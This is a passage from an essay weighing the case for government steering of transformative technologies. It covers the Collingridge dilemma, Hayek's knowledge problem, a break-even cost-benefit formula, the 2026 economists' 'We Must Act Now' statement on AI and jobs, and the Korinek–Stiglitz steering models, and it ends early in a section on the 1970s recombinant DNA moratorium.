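# Government steering of transformative technologies: the arguments for and against, and how much confidence in AI's trajectory it requires

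## What steering a technology means, and what it requires a government to know

Steering a technology means deliberate government action to change its direction, pace or uses through rules, taxes, subsidies, purchases or bans. Governments also shape technologies all the time, often without meaning to, as when a patent law or a road budget changes what engineers find worth building. A government that steers is trying to alter the technology's trajectory, meaning what the technology can do, when, and who uses it for what. Much of the current argument concerns transformative AI, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people want governments to act before anyone knows the effects of such systems, which scholars call upstream governance. Others prefer downstream governance, which responds to effects once they are visible, because they doubt that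 any government knows enough to do better.

Steering a technology can mean four different things. A government can try to change the technology's direction. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes how the US Congress did this in 2003 with a nanotechnology research act that required nanoscale research to integrate societal concerns. A government can also change the pace, as the United States did when it stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" studies, which sought to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals, while experts assessed the risk. It can restrict uses or access, as governments do when they limit who may possess uranium. Finally, it can build the capacity to act later without restricting anyone now. Under the same 2003 act, the National Science Foundation gave $6.2 million to a centre at Arizona State University and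 $5 million to another at Santa Barbara to study over five years how nanotechnology might affect society.

These activities need very different amounts of foresight. A government can fund a research centre if it believes only that something in the area may turn out to matter, but it needs a view about which direction is better to redirect a field. It can also prepare through law. A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that brings a stricter rule into force. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in law, above which duties apply.

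### The case for acting early

Part of the case for steering is economic. Buyers and sellers agree on a price between themselves, and that price can leave out costs that fall on other people. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how the benefits of new technologies tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. Coal-fired electricity is an example, because customers' bills did not reflect the deaths it caused. The article estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls.

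A harm like that can in principle be remedied later, but people want to act early because they suspect that later will be too late. Firms build plants around a design, workers train on it, and customers change their habits, which gives all of them a reason to resist change. Economists call this lock-in. The standard form of the worry is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar of technology David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a sentence that Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints. By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

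The dilemma doesn't favour early action, although supporters of early action often quote it. It gives one reason to act early and another to expect early action to go wrong. Winickoff (2023), an official at the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), summarised it on a slide, saying that governing earlier risks misguided or unnecessary rules, while governing later means the technology is already built in. Collingridge's own advice was mostly about making mistakes correctable. Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted decision-makers to keep options open, make systems tolerant of error, and prefer many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. None of this requires a good forecast of what will go wrong.

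The UCLA Law Review article, which looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, suggests that the dilemma is less strict in practice than the aphorism implies. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what combustion gases do. In civil aviation, engineers cannot calculate every path to a disaster, but flying has stayed very safe because a limited set of competent operators use standard designs with layers of redundancy. The hard cases were of three kinds. Sometimes the mechanism of harm was new, as when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, then in wide use, deplete the ozone layer. Sometimes the harm depended on how people used the technology, as with smartphones and driving. And sometimes the "technology" was a loose group of capabilities under one name, so any rule written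 for that name covered too much or too little.

The article puts artificial intelligence among those loose bundles. If that is right, as seems very likely for a general-purpose system, both halves of the dilemma are serious for AI. Its harms are difficult to foresee, and a rule about "AI" is likely to target the wrong things.

Anticipatory governance developed in response to the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. It means studying a technology's possible futures and building institutions and rules before its harms appear. David Guston, who helped develop the idea at the Arizona State centre, distinguishes anticipation from prediction and wants scientists and citizens to deliberate over several plausible futures instead of relying on one. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage emerging technologies "while such management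 is still possible". That phrase reflects Collingridge's worry that technologies become harder to control once they are entrenched.

The centre's work had three main strands: foresight, public engagement, and integration, which brought social scientists into laboratories. In 2008 the centre ran a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement at six locations across the United States. It also held scenario workshops with research teams. After one of these workshops, a group designing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear changed its research focus as a result. The effect was real but small, since it was limited to one laboratory, and Guston is reporting on his own centre. Critics raised the more basic difficulty that nanotechnology was an indistinct thing to govern and that the public knew almost nothing about it. Guston took up this criticism in 2014.

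The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) carries the approach into ministries. It has five elements:

- guiding values, which governments and innovators are to work into a technology from agenda-setting to deployment;
- strategic intelligence, such as horizon scanning and technology assessment;
- engagement with stakeholders and the wider public;
- agile regulation, including "sandboxes" where firms test products under a regulator's supervision;
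- international co-operation.

How the five elements apply depends on the technology's stage of development. Quantum computing, whose risks and benefits are still rather speculative, needs different treatment from synthetic biology, which the OECD notes has begun to industrialise. Governments now have some practical aids based on this thinking. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes a toolkit for neurotechnology and a health tool made with the World Health Organization. But the five elements are procedures, and a ministry could follow all of them and still not know how likely a harm has to be before it should forbid something.

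### The knowledge problem

The best-known argument that governments cannot know enough comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning of a whole economy, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among individuals in often contradictory pieces. A shipper knows which tramp steamer would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about a passing opportunity. Much of this knowledge cannot enter into statistics, because compiling a statistic means lumping together things whose differences may matter for the decision. Prices get round this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them need to know whether a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

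This is the knowledge problem. Later writers often add that some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to put it into words. Hayek's essay doesn't use the word, but it contains a similar idea. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on the blog Streetwise Professor, makes the point about tacit knowledge against the hope that AI could now run a planned economy. Some of the knowledge also does not exist yet. A market is partly a way of finding out what people want and what firms can make cheaply, so a planner who gathered every fact available today would still lack those that people can learn only by trying, which for a new technology are probably most of them.

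It is less clear how far an argument against planning an economy applies to a rule about one technology. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* applies it in full, arguing that government cannot regulate AI effectively because neither federal nor state regulators know what AI should become. That seems too quick, because a government can ban one use or require a safety test without deciding what AI should become. Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. Whether a modified virus can spread between mammals is a scientific question of this kind. Knowing which tasks in a freight office a language model should take over, and which it should leave to the clerks, is much more like the shipper's knowledge. A government would need a good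 deal of that knowledge to follow the economists who in 2026 called for steering AI towards work that complements people.

Prices also leave out some information. Hayek's mechanism works for tin because the people who use tin pay for it. Power companies did not pay for the damage to the lungs of people downwind, so the price of coal power did not reflect that harm. Hayek's argument therefore gives no reason to expect markets to account for it. His argument does apply to the government's remedy, because an official setting a tax on soot still has to guess how large the harm is and what each firm could cheaply do about it.

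Nearly thirty years later, in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) put the point in terms of prediction. He asked the audience to imagine a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, an observer would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, which nobody can find out. But an observer who knows the rules can still tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called such forecasts pattern predictions and considered them proper science because they can turn out false. He objected to acting as if one knew the details. He wanted policymakers to work more like a gardener, who provides the right conditions for growth, than like a craftsman, who shapes the object.

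So the lecture is not an argument for doing nothing. It suggests asking whether a proposal to steer a technology depends on predicting a general pattern or specific details. Income support for anyone who loses work to automation needs only a pattern, such as "AI will reduce the demand for some kinds of office work." A retraining scheme for insurance adjusters needs a detail, such as "Insurance adjusters will lose their jobs by 2029," and wastes its money if that prediction is wrong.

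Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, uses similar doubts to justify a default rule in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He argues that people should generally be free to build and sell new technologies without prior approval, that society should deal with problems afterwards, and that whoever wants a restriction bears the burden of proof. He opposes the precautionary principle, a family of rules that lets, or requires, governments to act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. The version he attacks is the strictest, under which developers must first prove their product harmless. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that a society that refuses to try anything until it knows the outcome will not learn the outcome, and will keep living with old dangers that some new product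 might have removed.

Thierer allows exceptions. He writes that precaution might make sense where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he wants a strict benefit-cost analysis in each case. These two requirements conflict. A benefit-cost analysis can justify precaution against an unlikely harm if the harm is large enough, but requiring a harm to be both highly probable and catastrophic would exclude most of the risks that worry people about AI. Requiring it to be immediate is also a problem, since a harm may be decades away but easiest to prevent now. Thierer has since applied Hayek's ideas directly to AI in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026).

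The economist Daron Acemoglu used Hayek to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He rejects the idea that AI could do the planner's job. Even if a machine could handle all the computation, he argues, it could not cope with knowledge that never enters statistics, and the concentration of power would be dangerous in any case. His main point is that a market led by a few companies whose business is centralising information may not supply the decentralisation Hayek valued. He named Alphabet and Microsoft as the leaders at the time, and imagined a large share of humanity getting its information from a single model. Someone who shares Hayek's concerns might then have to embrace some regulation.

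The argument refutes the assumption that knowledge stays dispersed when governments leave AI alone, but it does not show that officials would be better informed. It therefore supports rules based on a visible pattern, such as a few firms controlling most of the data, more strongly than it supports rules about what those firms should build. A regulator could also come to serve the firms it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture, which could leave the same few companies in charge with government approval.

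### How much confidence is enough

People arguing over whether a government "knows enough" tend to conflate several questions: what the technology will do, what harm will follow, whether the proposed measure will work, and whether there will be time to act later. Confidence about one is poor evidence for the others. Manufacturers understood chlorofluorocarbons well as products but did not know that they damaged the ozone layer. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research knew what they wanted to stop, but according to the UCLA Law Review article, researchers readily got round the wording. Governments let millions of dirty cars on to the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which according to the article counts as a success only if the environment does not collapse in the meantime.

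Simple arithmetic can hold most of this together. Suppose a measure costs K, counting the benefits people lose because of it, and society pays K whether or not the harm ever comes. Let H be the size of the harm, p the probability that it comes if the government does nothing, and q the share of it that the measure would remove. Doing nothing then costs p·H on average. Acting costs K plus whatever harm remains, which is p·(1 − q)·H on average. Subtract one from the other, and acting pays if

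p·q·H > K

The break-even probability, the lowest probability of the forecast harm at which the measure is worth its cost, is therefore K/(qH). With a cost of 10 and a harm of 200 (billions of dollars, say), everything turns on how well the measure works:

| Share of the harm removed (q) | Harm prevented if it comes (qH) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50% |
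| 0.04 | 8 | 125% |

The measure in the bottom row would be justified only if the probability of harm were 125%, which is impossible. The government would spend 10 to prevent a harm of 8, so it should turn the measure down even if it were certain of the harm.

The probability p is usually itself a product of other probabilities. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI systems will become able to do some dangerous thing, and thinks that if they do, the chance of serious harm is 20%. Then p is 18%, which is high enough to justify the measure in the top row but far too low to justify the one below it. Better forecasts of what AI can do won't help much, because even certainty about the capability would raise p only to 20%.

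Much of the dispute is about quantities other than p. The knowledge problem mostly affects q and K. Officials without local knowledge write rules that don't achieve their purpose, which lowers q. The benefits lost include products nobody has thought of yet, which no estimate of K will include. If the true K in the top row is 40 rather than 10, the break-even probability rises from 10% to 40%. A measure can even add to the harm it was meant to reduce, in which case q is negative and no probability justifies acting.

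Arguments from catastrophe rely on a larger H instead. If the harm rises from 200 to 20,000, the weak measure in the bottom row, which removes only 4% of it, breaks even at 1.25%. A person can therefore accept nearly everything Hayek said about ignorance and still want a restriction, provided the harm is large enough. But a large enough H can justify almost any measure, even a poor one at a low probability, and even one whose own worst case nobody has included in K. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that steps to avert one catastrophe may create the risk of another.

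The formula K/(qH) also leaves out learning over time. It applies to a decision that a government makes once, with fixed estimates. Economists use the term option value for the gain from keeping a choice open until they know more. This can favour holding off a rule that would be hard to repeal, or slowing a technology that would be hard to recall. Which of these weighs more depends largely on whether there will be time to act later, which the formula also omits.

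## Steering AI towards work that complements people: the economists' statement of 2026

In July 2026, economists argued publicly about whether there will be time to act later. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement of three short points called "We Must Act Now". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Within days, the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, as Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

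The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They called on economists, governments and the technology industry to start studying at once what transformative AI would do to the economy, and to set up safeguards, institutions and incentives that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

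Nearly all the dispute since then has been about that final clause. Noah Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026) quotes Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who recalls that he did not feel able to sign the organisers' first version, helped to revise it, and signed mainly because he agreed with the ending. Acemoglu has argued for more than a decade that AI needs redirecting, because he sees the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as in effect a programme for pushing people out of meaningful work. Smith guesses that Acemoglu contributed the words about steering, which seems likely.

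Other signatories defended the statement on different grounds. Korinek argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cunningham said that economists were driving in fog and needed a coordinated effort to see better, which supports research but doesn't obviously require anyone to steer AI. These two readings of the statement require very different amounts of confidence in AI's trajectory, and the wording allowed people to sign with either in mind. The political scientist Dave Karpf called it about the most anodyne document imaginable. The free-market economist David Henderson, in *This is something*, agreed with the first two points but thought "steer" sounded a lot like government control, and was disappointed that Cowen and his colleague Alex Tabarrok had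 signed.

The statement listed no policies. This was one of Smith's reasons for not signing, since he did not want to endorse whatever the organisers might propose next. Concrete measures have to be found in what individual signatories have written or in what governments have begun to do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his administration to review early warning signs of disruption in the labour market and to consider remedies. On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution called these remedies old answers in search of a new question, and said they included subsidised employment and worker-owned firms.

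### Why a market might automate too much

The clause is based partly on Acemoglu's idea of "so-so" technologies, which displace workers but add little to productivity. Suppose a shop pays a cashier $20 an hour. Replacing the cashier with a machine that costs $2 an hour leaves $18 for the owner, the customers or the remaining staff to spend elsewhere, which creates work for other people. A machine that costs $19 an hour displaces the same cashier but leaves only $1. The usual example is the self-checkout kiosk, where customers take over the cashier's job and the shop saves little. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay against steering, accepts that such technologies exist and would leave the economy with fewer jobs, but its author doubts that officials could identify them.

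Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask more generally which technologies a government would choose if it cared how income is divided. (Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, also signed the statement.) They compare a competitive market with an imaginary planner, which economists use to work out the best a government could do. Firms in the market choose the technology that gets the most output from the available labour and capital. A planner who could move money between people at no cost would choose the same technology and then share out the proceeds. The planner would choose differently only when transfers are costly or impossible, because the choice of technology is then also a way to distribute income.

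In an earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) work this through for an economy with two kinds of people: workers, who own only their labour, and capital owners, who own only machines. Machines do a fraction A of all tasks and workers do the rest. With K units of capital and L units of labour, output is

F = (K/A)^A · (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

and the owners' share of income is simply A. Let K be 60 and L be 40. Output then peaks at 100 when machines do 60% of the tasks. The market settles there, the owners earn 60 and the workers earn 40.

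Now put a planner in charge who gives both groups equal weight and measures each group's welfare by the logarithm of its income, so that an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to the poorer side. What she does depends on how well she can move money:

| Who chooses the technology | Tasks automated | Output | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, no transfers | 60% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
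| Planner, transfers impossible | 55% | 99.5 | 44.8 | 54.7 |
| Planner, transfers lose 5% on the way | 59% | 100 (just under) | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| Planner, transfers cost nothing | 60% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With steering alone, in the second row, workers gain almost 5 units and the economy loses only half a unit, because small changes in automation near the peak barely affect output but shift income almost one for one. The case for steering weakens quickly in the lower rows. A tax and benefit system that wastes a twentieth of what it transfers does more for workers than steering alone, and a planner who has one would steer the technology only slightly. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more when safety nets are weak. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) illustrates the bottom row with a different model. AI cuts the wages of the workers it can replace and raises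 those of the workers it helps, and taxes on the second group can leave everyone better off. But the model assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax, so the transfers waste nothing.

For a planner who can steer but not transfer, Korinek and Stiglitz derive the tax she should put on any technology:

τ = − Σₕ (∂wₕ/∂A) · Cov(u′, ℓₕ)

Here h stands for a factor of production, such as unskilled labour, and ∂wₕ/∂A is how much its pay changes when firms use more of the technology. The covariance measures whether the people who own a lot of that factor also benefit most from an extra dollar. If they do, and the technology raises their pay, the tax is negative, which means a subsidy. Korinek explains the idea more plainly in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. An innovation tends to be good for workers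 if it makes them more productive instead of replacing them, if much of the value it creates goes to labour, and if demand grows a lot when the product gets cheaper. The effect on workers matters more when they are poor.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) consider how useful steering is as the value of labour falls gradually towards zero, as it might if machines could do nearly everything. At first steering becomes more valuable, because workers are getting poorer and the larger transfers they need are increasingly expensive to make. Beyond some threshold it becomes less valuable, because it works through wages, which are by then very low. A technology that lifts wages by a tenth gives 4 to workers who earn 40 but only 0.2 to workers who earn 2. The best policy then relies more on redistribution.

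That result is a problem for the statement, because the more firmly someone believes its first two points, that AI may soon become radically more powerful and transform the economy, the sooner they should expect steering towards complementary work to lose its value. Korinek answers that the two policies belong to different periods. Steering now allows time to build institutions for an economy with less work, such as a universal income that grows with non-labour income, or public stakes in AI companies. This answer is coherent, but it makes the case for steering depend on a middle forecast, in which AI becomes powerful enough to damage wages but doesn't quickly go on to make most labour nearly worthless.

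### Telling a complement from a substitute

A finance ministry could estimate the covariance in the tax formula from records it already has. The other term, a technology's effect on pay, is much harder to estimate, and for a new technology someone has to forecast it. Smith thinks this is basically impossible. Inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions, and the more general the invention, the less they know. In 1765, James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, so he could not have said whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

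Smith's best example is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years. Hiring and salaries in radiology have boomed instead. Hinton predicted both what the software could do and what this would mean for the job, but the second does not follow from the first. Korinek and Stiglitz's own draft contains a plausible explanation. Doctors both diagnose and advise, and patients need both, so making diagnosis cheaper can raise the value of the advice.

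The Economic Innovation Group's essay breaks the forecasting problem down further. To identify a so-so technology, a regulator would have to predict three things:

- whether people will use it to help a worker or to do the work without one, and how this changes the worker's other tasks;
- how far it will raise productivity, and whether the firm, its suppliers or its customers will hire more people as a result;
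- which later technologies will build on it, and what those will do to jobs.

The third seems close to hopeless. In 1964, several years after building the first laser, Theodore Maiman called the laser "a solution seeking a problem."

Even in theory, a tool that complements people in the everyday sense can lower their pay. Brynjolfsson wants AI to complement people instead of imitating them, and the natural example is an assistant that makes each worker more productive. Whether this raises wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can swap labour for capital. Most economists put it below one, meaning that firms need some of each. In Korinek and Stiglitz's formula, with an elasticity of one half and equal amounts of capital and labour, an assistant that doubles what every worker can do raises output by a third but lowers the wage by 11%, because firms now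 have plenty of effective labour and too few machines to go with it. Doubling the productivity of the machines instead would raise the wage by 78%. In time firms would buy more machines, which would help wages in the first case too.

Driving is a real example of this. In conference slides, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrast Google Maps, which has enabled millions of people to earn money as drivers, with Google's self-driving cars, which threaten to put millions of drivers out of work. But the 2021 draft notes that ride-hailing platforms let drivers complete more trips in the same time, made experienced taxi drivers' skills less valuable, and seem to have lowered drivers' earnings. A regulator in 2005 would have had trouble deciding whether to subsidise digital maps to help drivers.

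Smith concludes that a panel of experts would reward and punish lines of research more or less at random. The two-person economy gives a rough idea of how much better than random the panel would have to be. Suppose officials try to lower automation from 60% to 55%, but sometimes mistake a substitute for a complement and raise it to 65%. On the planner's own measure of welfare, the mistake does about three times as much harm as the success does good, because it takes income from the side that already has less. The officials would have to be right about 76% of the time to do as well as leaving the market alone. If they attempt a change of only one percentage point, being right 55% of the time is enough. These figures suggest that a panel with modest skill could do some good with small changes but would do harm with large ones, though they leave out the cost of running the programme and would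 change with different weights.

Korinek would ask grant applicants to assess how their work might affect different kinds of workers, making some of this forecasting a routine part of funding research. The Economic Innovation Group's essay counts current practice as an advantage of research grants, because no official reviewing an application asks about labour demand, so the grant does not depend on a guess about it. A wrong assessment would do little harm if the funder only read it, but if it decided which projects got money, it would face the same accuracy test as Smith's panel.

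The essay also describes how automation eliminated what was then one of the most common jobs for American women. In the 1930s AT&T was replacing telephone operators with mechanical switches. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working years later, and that those who found new jobs tended to earn less. Later groups of young women suffered no lasting harm, because firms in other sectors hired them at wages that were not much lower. The mechanical switches eventually led to the digital ones that telecommunications now depends on.

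Even a government that had perfectly foreseen the operators' losses could have made a bad decision by blocking the switches. The harm fell mainly on people already in the job, and the essay concludes that policy should reduce their losses and help them move to other work. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model, in which it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still in the labour force, and to stop once they have retired. Payments to people who lose their jobs could do much the same, and would require only what Hayek called a pattern prediction.

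Smith also asks who would do the steering. The Economic Innovation Group's essay and Cochrane both predict that the largest AI companies would, since officials depend on them for technical knowledge and a goal as loose as "complementing humans" is easy to interpret in their favor. Cochrane notes that taxi firms wanted the government to stop Uber, and that Waymo now faces the same demands on behalf of Uber's drivers. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement. Their signatures don't prove anything about their motives, but a rule about which kinds of AI are good for workers would also affect their employers' rivals. Regulatory capture seems a more serious danger with such a rule than with one that has a measurable target.

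### Market failure and the tax code

Cochrane's main complaint is that the signatories skipped economists' procedure for judging regulation, which is to document a market failure, then show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. He has a point about the basic Korinek–Stiglitz model. The market in that model produces as much as it can, and nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The planner intervenes because she dislikes how income is divided, and anyone who agrees with her still has to explain why taxes and benefits can't deal with it. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that large transfers may be politically hard to sustain, and that people get identity and pride from work as well as money.

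The model's extensions do contain market failures. Firms may choose a less productive process because it makes workers easier to replace and so weakens their bargaining power; the draft gives conveyor belts and standardised procedures in fast food as possible examples. Wages in the model also do not reflect the meaning or company a job provides, so firms ignore both when they choose technologies. A government could in principle improve on the market in both cases. But the draft shows only that such failures can happen, so Cochrane could fairly ask how large they are.

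A more promising reply to both Smith and Cochrane is that the government is already steering by accident, through taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz describe labour as the most highly taxed factor in the economy, and cite Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who put the effective US tax rate in the 2010s at a little over 25% on labour and about 10% on equipment and software. By their estimate, the rate on equipment and software fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

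A gap like that between the taxes on labor and machines can make so-so automation profitable. Suppose a worker will do a job for $20 and a machine can do it for $22. If tax adds 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the machine, the employer would pay $25 for the worker and $23.10 for the machine, and so buys the machine even though it uses more resources. With a 15% tax on both, the worker costs $23 and the machine $25.30, so the worker keeps the job. Setting equal rates doesn't require a forecast of AI or a judgment about whether the machine is a complement or a substitute.

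This argument requires less confidence in AI's trajectory than any other argument for steering, but the policy would achieve less than the signatories want. AI that assists people is software too, so a higher tax on software would fall on Google Maps, which helps drivers, as well as on Waymo, which replaces them. The tax would remove an incentive to automate without favouring the kinds of AI that help people. It is also not obvious that equal rates are best, since heavier taxes on investment can slow the growth that raises wages in the long run. Korinek suggests a targeted tax on technologies that purely replace labour as a possible next step, but governments would then have to forecast which technologies will do so.

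Some evidence suggests that firms respond to such taxes. In 2018 South Korea cut its tax credit for investment in automation from 7% to 3% for large firms, and installations of industrial robots fell in the affected industries, according to ITIF (2026), a think tank critical of robot taxes. That shows only that a tax can slow adoption, but theory gives a reason why workers might also gain. In the robot-tax example in the 2025 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper, robots are perfect substitutes for workers, so no employer will pay a worker more than a robot costs. If a robot costs $20 an hour, wages cannot rise above $20, and a tax of $2 lifts that ceiling to $22. The tax also makes production more expensive, so the planner imposes it only if she gives workers enough extra weight. In practice, very few machines are perfect substitutes for a whole worker.

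### What has happened to jobs so far

The most cited evidence of harm comes from Brynjolfsson's Canaries Dashboard, which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations almost in real time. Its main finding, reported in *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. The sample is very large, and payroll records are more reliable than survey answers, but the pattern does not establish that AI caused the decline. Cochrane points out that graduate hiring comes in waves, and thinks many graduates are badly prepared for technical work.

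Researchers also define "exposed" in different ways. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Two use records of what people do with AI systems. The other three are systematically higher, and use experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI in job advertisements. The five measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A finding about exposed occupations may therefore depend on the measure used.

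On the other side, Smith shows that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT, and that the rate for young college graduates has hardly changed. Cochrane cites an unemployment rate of 4.1%. These figures are good evidence against mass displacement so far, but weak evidence against the dashboard's finding. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of all employment, a 4% fall in their number would lower total employment by 0.08%, too little to notice in national statistics. The nearly unchanged rate for young graduates is stronger evidence against the finding, although graduates who can't get the jobs they trained for may be working elsewhere for less.

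Studies of individual firms may also be less reassuring than they look. Smith cites one which found that companies that adopt AI hire more than others in their industry. But growing companies may simply be more likely to buy new software, and an adopter can expand by taking business from rivals that then shed staff. Economists had the same difficulty with industrial robots. Korinek relies on work by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found lasting damage to employment and wages across whole manufacturing communities, while Smith says that many later studies contradict Acemoglu's claims about robots and hiring. Firm-level and local results can both be right, since a firm can hire more while employment in the town around it falls.

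Forecasts differ about as much as the evidence does. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs could be automated over the next decade or two. Nothing like that has happened in the thirteen years since, but the estimate was of what machines could do, and employers may not automate a job until long after it becomes possible. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Acemoglu, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, *AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026). There would be no net loss if the displaced workers found other work, but a forecast of displacement alone can't show whether they will.

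Smith concludes that inaction may be the right economic policy for now, since AI as companies are building it may already complement workers fairly well. But he regards the security threat from AI as very severe and wants governments to act on it. These positions are consistent because a security measure can target a specific danger without anyone knowing whether a tool will raise or lower wages. The harm it prevents may also be large enough to justify acting even if the probability is low.

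### Whether a government could respond later

Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on this subject for fifteen years, also refused to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to the final clause, which he sees as upstream governance. He argues that AI's effects may be small, that existing institutions may cope with them, and that the new measures may be bad ideas. He wonders how many of the people who called for a pause in large AI experiments in 2023 still think it would have helped. He counters the dashboard's figures with rising software job postings, fairly low unemployment among younger workers and growing median incomes.

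McAfee then rewrote the statement. His version keeps the call to understand the economics of transformative AI, but replaces steering with building "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever challenges arrive. He therefore wants governments to prepare, and doesn't dispute Cunningham's point about the fog. He differs from Korinek mainly over speed. McAfee expects AI to transform the economy but does not believe it will do so in an unprecedented way by 2030, so he thinks governments will be able to watch and react. If Korinek is right that societies have only a few years, a government that waits for clear evidence in the employment statistics may not respond until after the workers AI displaces have lost their jobs. That is a reason to have unemployment insurance and retraining money ready, but it doesn't make anyone better at picking complementary technologies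 in advance.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest something close to McAfee's position. They concede that the more fundamental an innovation is, the harder their policies will be to apply, and propose that governments could commit in advance to measures they would take only once the innovation's effects are clear. An inventor who expected a tax on products that turn out to replace workers, or a reward for those that turn out to help them, would have a reason to consider early which a product would do, and may know more about that than an official does. The government would not have to forecast these effects, but it would still have to work out afterwards which innovation had caused which change in jobs, and the studies of robots show how long economists can argue about that. The commitment would also have to be believable. Inventors who expected a later government to drop the tax, or to exempt companies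 that had by then grown powerful, would go on building whatever sold best.

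## Genetic engineering: a moratorium that was lifted and crop rules that stayed

In the 1970s, biologists halted some of their own genetic engineering experiments before anyone knew whether the work was dangerous. They promised to revise the restriction once they knew more, and they did, first replacing the halt with graded safety rules and then loosening those rules as evidence came in. European governments, by contrast, adopted strict approval rules for genetically modified crops in 1990, tightened them in 2001, and did not relax them until 2026, and then only for some plants.

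### The halt of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they could splice frog DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and the bacterium *E. coli* would copy it. Several groups planned to do the same with DNA from viruses. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous combination might spread.

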